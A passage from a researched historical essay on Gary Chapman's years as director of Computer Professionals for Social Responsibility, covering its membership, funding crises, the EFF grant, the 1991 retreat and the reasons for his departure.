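The following month, on 28 August, The Washington Post published a report by Evelyn Richards on Americans conducting "computer diplomacy" with the Soviets. Later writers have cited it for Chapman's position as director of CPSR, but those citations do not show that he organised an exchange or travelled to one. Reporters also called him for comment, as Beers had done. Duffy and Schuler both knew his work well, but neither mentioned a Soviet project in their tributes. Schuler wrote for the Public Sphere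 Project that Chapman worked for many years with disarmament groups in Italy and elsewhere, including the International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts. An interest in Soviet exchanges would fit with that work, but whether he took part in them remains unproven.

### 3,100 members

CPSR was largest in 1988–89, when it had 21 chapters and 3,100 dues-paying members. It was still small compared with the Association for Computing Machinery, which had 73,000 members in 1989, but it had spread well beyond Palo Alto, where it began. If the Palo Alto chapter still had about 280 members, and if everyone belonged to a chapter, the other twenty averaged about 140 each, which is respectable given Ornstein's doubts about a national organisation.

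Most of this growth probably happened while Chapman was director, so he may deserve credit for it. He gave CPSR a full-time spokesman and a regular newsletter, and without someone in that job the founders might well have given up.

CPSR was already growing quickly in 1984, before Chapman could have had much effect. New chapters first appeared in cities where computer specialists had strong ties to the Palo Alto group, so personal contacts mattered too. Volunteers also did most of what Roberts called CPSR's "homework", the technical study that made its arguments worth hearing. Star Wars attracted some members because it gave computer scientists a specific reason to worry about their own field.

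By 1991 CPSR's membership had fallen by about a third, to 2,100. Chapman had been director for most of that time, and there is no sign that he had become worse at his job. Ornstein thought CPSR declined because the Cold War was ending and the threat no longer seemed immediate. This suggests that politics mattered more than management, but yearly membership figures from before and after Chapman's appointment would be a better test of his effect.

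## Why did Chapman's time as director end around 1991?

Chapman stepped down as director to run the 21st Century Project, which he had started at CPSR to turn American technology policy towards civilian and environmental goals. He most likely announced the move in 1990 and left in 1991. By then CPSR was losing members, short of money and divided over its purpose. None of the colleagues who wrote about him suggested that the board pushed him out, but his own explanation has not been found.

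### Three crises

Finn and DuPont quote an email of 28 February 1991 in which Eric Roberts, by then CPSR's president, told members that the organisation had faced "three separate crises", in its programme, its finances and its activist base. He added that all three had lasted so long that "crisis" no longer seemed the right word.

The programme crisis arose because the Cold War began to end in 1989. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses a "Doomsday Clock" to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. It moved the hands back from six minutes before midnight to ten in 1990, and to seventeen in 1991, the safest setting in the clock's history.

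At CPSR's annual meeting in the autumn of 1989, Terry Winograd, then president, asked members what these changes meant for the group. Some of its leaders wanted to continue the old work on dangerous military systems, some wanted to take up several subjects at once, and others were ready to close CPSR down. Those who wanted to continue had a reasonable case, because both superpowers still had thousands of nuclear weapons and still relied on computers to warn of an attack. But it was getting harder to raise money for that work.

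The foundations that had supported CPSR in its early years had stopped giving. Roberts called the 1989 shortage "the most serious fiscal crisis we have had since our founding". Finn and DuPont do not explain why the foundations withdrew. Those that had paid CPSR to oppose nuclear war may have thought, as many CPSR members did, that the danger was passing.

Membership was still about 3,000 in April 1989, according to *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*, a notice sent to an academic mailing list (Giampapa, 1989). It fell to 2,100 by 1991 and 1,800 by 1995. A July 1990 press release gave the figure as "over 20,000 members" (CPSR, 1990), almost certainly a typing error. If the writer meant "over 2,000", the decline had probably begun by then, while Chapman was still there.

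The loss of activists hurt CPSR more than the membership totals show. When an ordinary member did not renew, CPSR lost only a subscription, but it had depended on volunteers like the founders for its technical studies, and many of the founders had left or were doing less for it.

### The 21st Century Project

Chapman's project offered CPSR a way out of its programme crisis. CPSR had spent the 1980s opposing things the government wanted to build, and he now wanted to propose what the government should fund instead. Finn and DuPont quote the project's aim of directing technology policy "toward peaceful, productive, and environmentally sound goals". Chapman had already argued that a civilian agency should fund computer science, and the project extended similar thinking to technology policy as a whole.

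The end of the Cold War made this work more timely. The Pentagon could no longer point to the Soviet Union to justify its research budget, so Congress might listen to other ideas. Chapman still thought along these lines in 1999. In *Projecting the 21st Century*, an interview with Lebkowsky (1999), he said that the Cold War had been the last organising principle of technology policy and that the country now needed a new one. In a newspaper column that year, *A Moral Project for 21st Century*, he called for moving hundreds of thousands of scientists and engineers to "peaceful and sustainable work". Neither piece explains why he left CPSR, but they show that the project was a lasting interest and not just an excuse to leave.

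A general call for better priorities is harder to organise around than opposition to Star Wars. The campaign over SEMATECH, a consortium that chip companies had formed in 1987 to compete with Japan, gave the project a specific target. The Pentagon paid about half of the consortium's costs. Chip factories use toxic chemicals, which had already polluted water supplies in Silicon Valley. In the summer of 1990, a CPSR Newsletter article on SEMATECH, toxic chemicals and industrial policy explained the campaigners' concerns.

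The campaign suited Chapman's purpose because public money was already paying for the research. Campaigners could accept that the government should support an industry and still demand that it consider workers and the people living near the factories. The headline of Chapman's 1991 newsletter report on the campaign used the word "helps" for the 21st Century Project's part, which suggests a supporting role. Environmental groups and labour unions were probably at least as important.

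The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the project's planning and then awarded it $100,000. Finn and DuPont's reference list dates the newsletter's report of the $100,000 grant to summer 1990 but places it in volume 9, number 3, which is the summer 1991 issue. The volume number is probably right, because the newsletter was still reporting money for planning in fall 1990, and a foundation would normally pay for planning first. If so, Chapman decided to leave before he had the larger grant, or at least before CPSR announced it.

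### A grant that did not pay for a director

CPSR received a much bigger grant while Chapman was still in Palo Alto. On 10 July 1990, the day it announced its founding, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) awarded CPSR $275,000 over two years. Mitch Kapor, who had made his fortune from the Lotus spreadsheet, had founded EFF with John Gilmore and John Perry Barlow. According to Finn and DuPont, the grant was the largest single donation CPSR had ever received, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and an anonymous donor helped to pay for it.

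The money was for civil liberties work. In its press release, CPSR promised meetings in Washington between lawmakers, the FBI, the computer industry and computer users, including hackers. It also planned to write policy papers and monitor how the government investigated computer crime. Marc Rotenberg's Washington office was to do most of this work. The release listed Rotenberg as the main contact and Chapman, at the national office in Palo Alto, as the second.

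That autumn, according to Roberts's notes from the board, CPSR could not afford to replace Chapman immediately despite the record donation. This was probably because CPSR had to spend the grant, worth about $137,500 a year, on civil liberties. It still needed dues and general donations to pay a director and run the national office, and both sources were under strain.

Finn and DuPont think the grant probably saved CPSR from financial collapse. That is plausible, because EFF's money could cover work in Washington that CPSR would otherwise have had to fund itself. But CPSR was still short of money a year after the grant. Finn and DuPont report that it was at risk of being unable to pay its staff, citing newsletters from the summer and fall of 1991.

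The new partnership soon dominated The CPSR Newsletter. The first fifteen pages of the fall 1990 issue went to Barlow's "Crime and Puzzlement", a colourful account of hackers and the government's pursuit of them. EFF's mission statement and a legal overview followed. Page 31 carried the news that Rockefeller was funding the planning of Chapman's project. Barlow also gave the main speech at CPSR's annual meeting that year.

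The same issue raised privacy concerns about Lotus Marketplace, a database of American households and businesses. Finn and DuPont cite this as an example of CPSR publicly criticising Kapor's product, but Kapor had left Lotus in 1986, so it is weak evidence of CPSR's independence from its donor, EFF.

### The February 1991 retreat

Some of CPSR's founders thought it was moving in the wrong direction. They emailed their views before a leadership retreat in February 1991, and Finn and DuPont found the emails among Winograd's papers. Winograd complained that lawyers were producing most of the civil liberties work and that their arguments were "legal and social ones, not technical ones". He thought his own professional knowledge had little to do with it, and that the same was true of most members. Severo Ornstein agreed that CPSR's expertise did not qualify it to work on most of these problems.

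Winograd suggested splitting CPSR into two organisations, one for civil liberties and one for a "left-wing computer-professional community". Lucy Suchman wrote that people had long called the same changes either "drift" or "development". Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the work on unreliable computers in critical systems, especially military ones. He thought it was wrong to assume that world events had ended interest in the subject.

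Winograd and Ornstein were defending CPSR's founding principle that members should speak from professional knowledge. The principle suited a small group, since anyone can have an opinion about privacy. But applying it strictly would also have ruled out much of Chapman's work, including his legal and ethical case against autonomous weapons. The civil liberties work was getting results, so members who cared more about changing policy than about who supplied the arguments had good reason to continue it.

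Chapman's own view is uncertain. He had helped start the civil liberties work, and in 1991 he co-founded a conference on computers, freedom and privacy, so he probably didn't object to the subject itself. But his new project, on public spending and peaceful technology, was closer to CPSR's original concerns. He could have welcomed civil liberties as one subject among several and still disliked seeing it fill the newsletter.

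The retreat itself cannot have caused his departure, because CPSR was already dealing with the question of his replacement the previous autumn.

### When did he leave, and why?

The University of Texas at Austin dates Chapman's directorship from 1984 to 1991, and Hafner's obituary says he held the post for seven years. Douglas Schuler's notice for the Public Sphere Project gives 1985 to 1992, which is also seven years. Finn and DuPont count six years up to his announcement. If he started in 1984, those six years ended in 1990, which fits a departure in 1991.

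The main difficulty in dating Chapman's departure is the board's notes from the fall of 1990, which Finn and DuPont cite for the statement that CPSR went without an executive director "for some time". Notes written then could record a decision to leave the post empty, but not how long it stayed that way. Chapman may have been working out his notice, or he may already have left, in which case the university's date is slightly late. He was still at the national office in July 1990, so he cannot have left much before the fall.

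The evidence for 1991 is stronger than the evidence for 1992. Schuler's starting date also seems to be a year late. He may have counted some of the time when Chapman ran the 21st Century Project under CPSR's name, since CPSR published the project's report in 1993.

A bitter split is unlikely, because Chapman took a CPSR project with him and kept writing about it in the newsletter. He may still not have left entirely by choice, since a struggling charity has little to gain from publicising a dispute with its director. Money could also have influenced the decision without any dispute. The risk that CPSR could not pay its staff gave Chapman a good reason to look for his own grant, and the board might have been relieved to save his salary.

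Chapman most likely left because he wanted to work full-time on the project and CPSR's finances made this a sensible time to go. It is still unknown whether the board encouraged him, whether he had personal reasons, or why he chose Boston. The answers may be in files at Stanford. The Online Archive of California's *Records Accession ARCH-2014-081* lists CPSR folders on its personnel committee and retreats, and Stanford Libraries has a folder on the 21st Century Project in a separate collection.

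Finn and DuPont write that Chapman announced a move "to Boston and then to Texas", but he probably did not plan both moves in 1990. He joined the University of Texas only in 1994, and the latest newsletter they cite for this passage dates from 1995.

### After CPSR

CPSR held the first Computers, Freedom and Privacy conference in 1991, and the series ran until 2015. Chapman became a lecturer at the University of Texas at Austin's school of public affairs, where he directed the 21st Century Project. From 1995 to 2001 he wrote "Digital Nation", a technology column for the Los Angeles Times that appeared in more than 200 newspapers and websites. He later founded a summer school on digital media and democracy, according to UT Austin Portugal's *ISDT Director Gary Chapman suffers fatal heart attack* (2010). He died in Guatemala on 14 December 2010. When CPSR dissolved in May 2013, it gave him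 its last Norbert Wiener Award for Social and Professional Responsibility.
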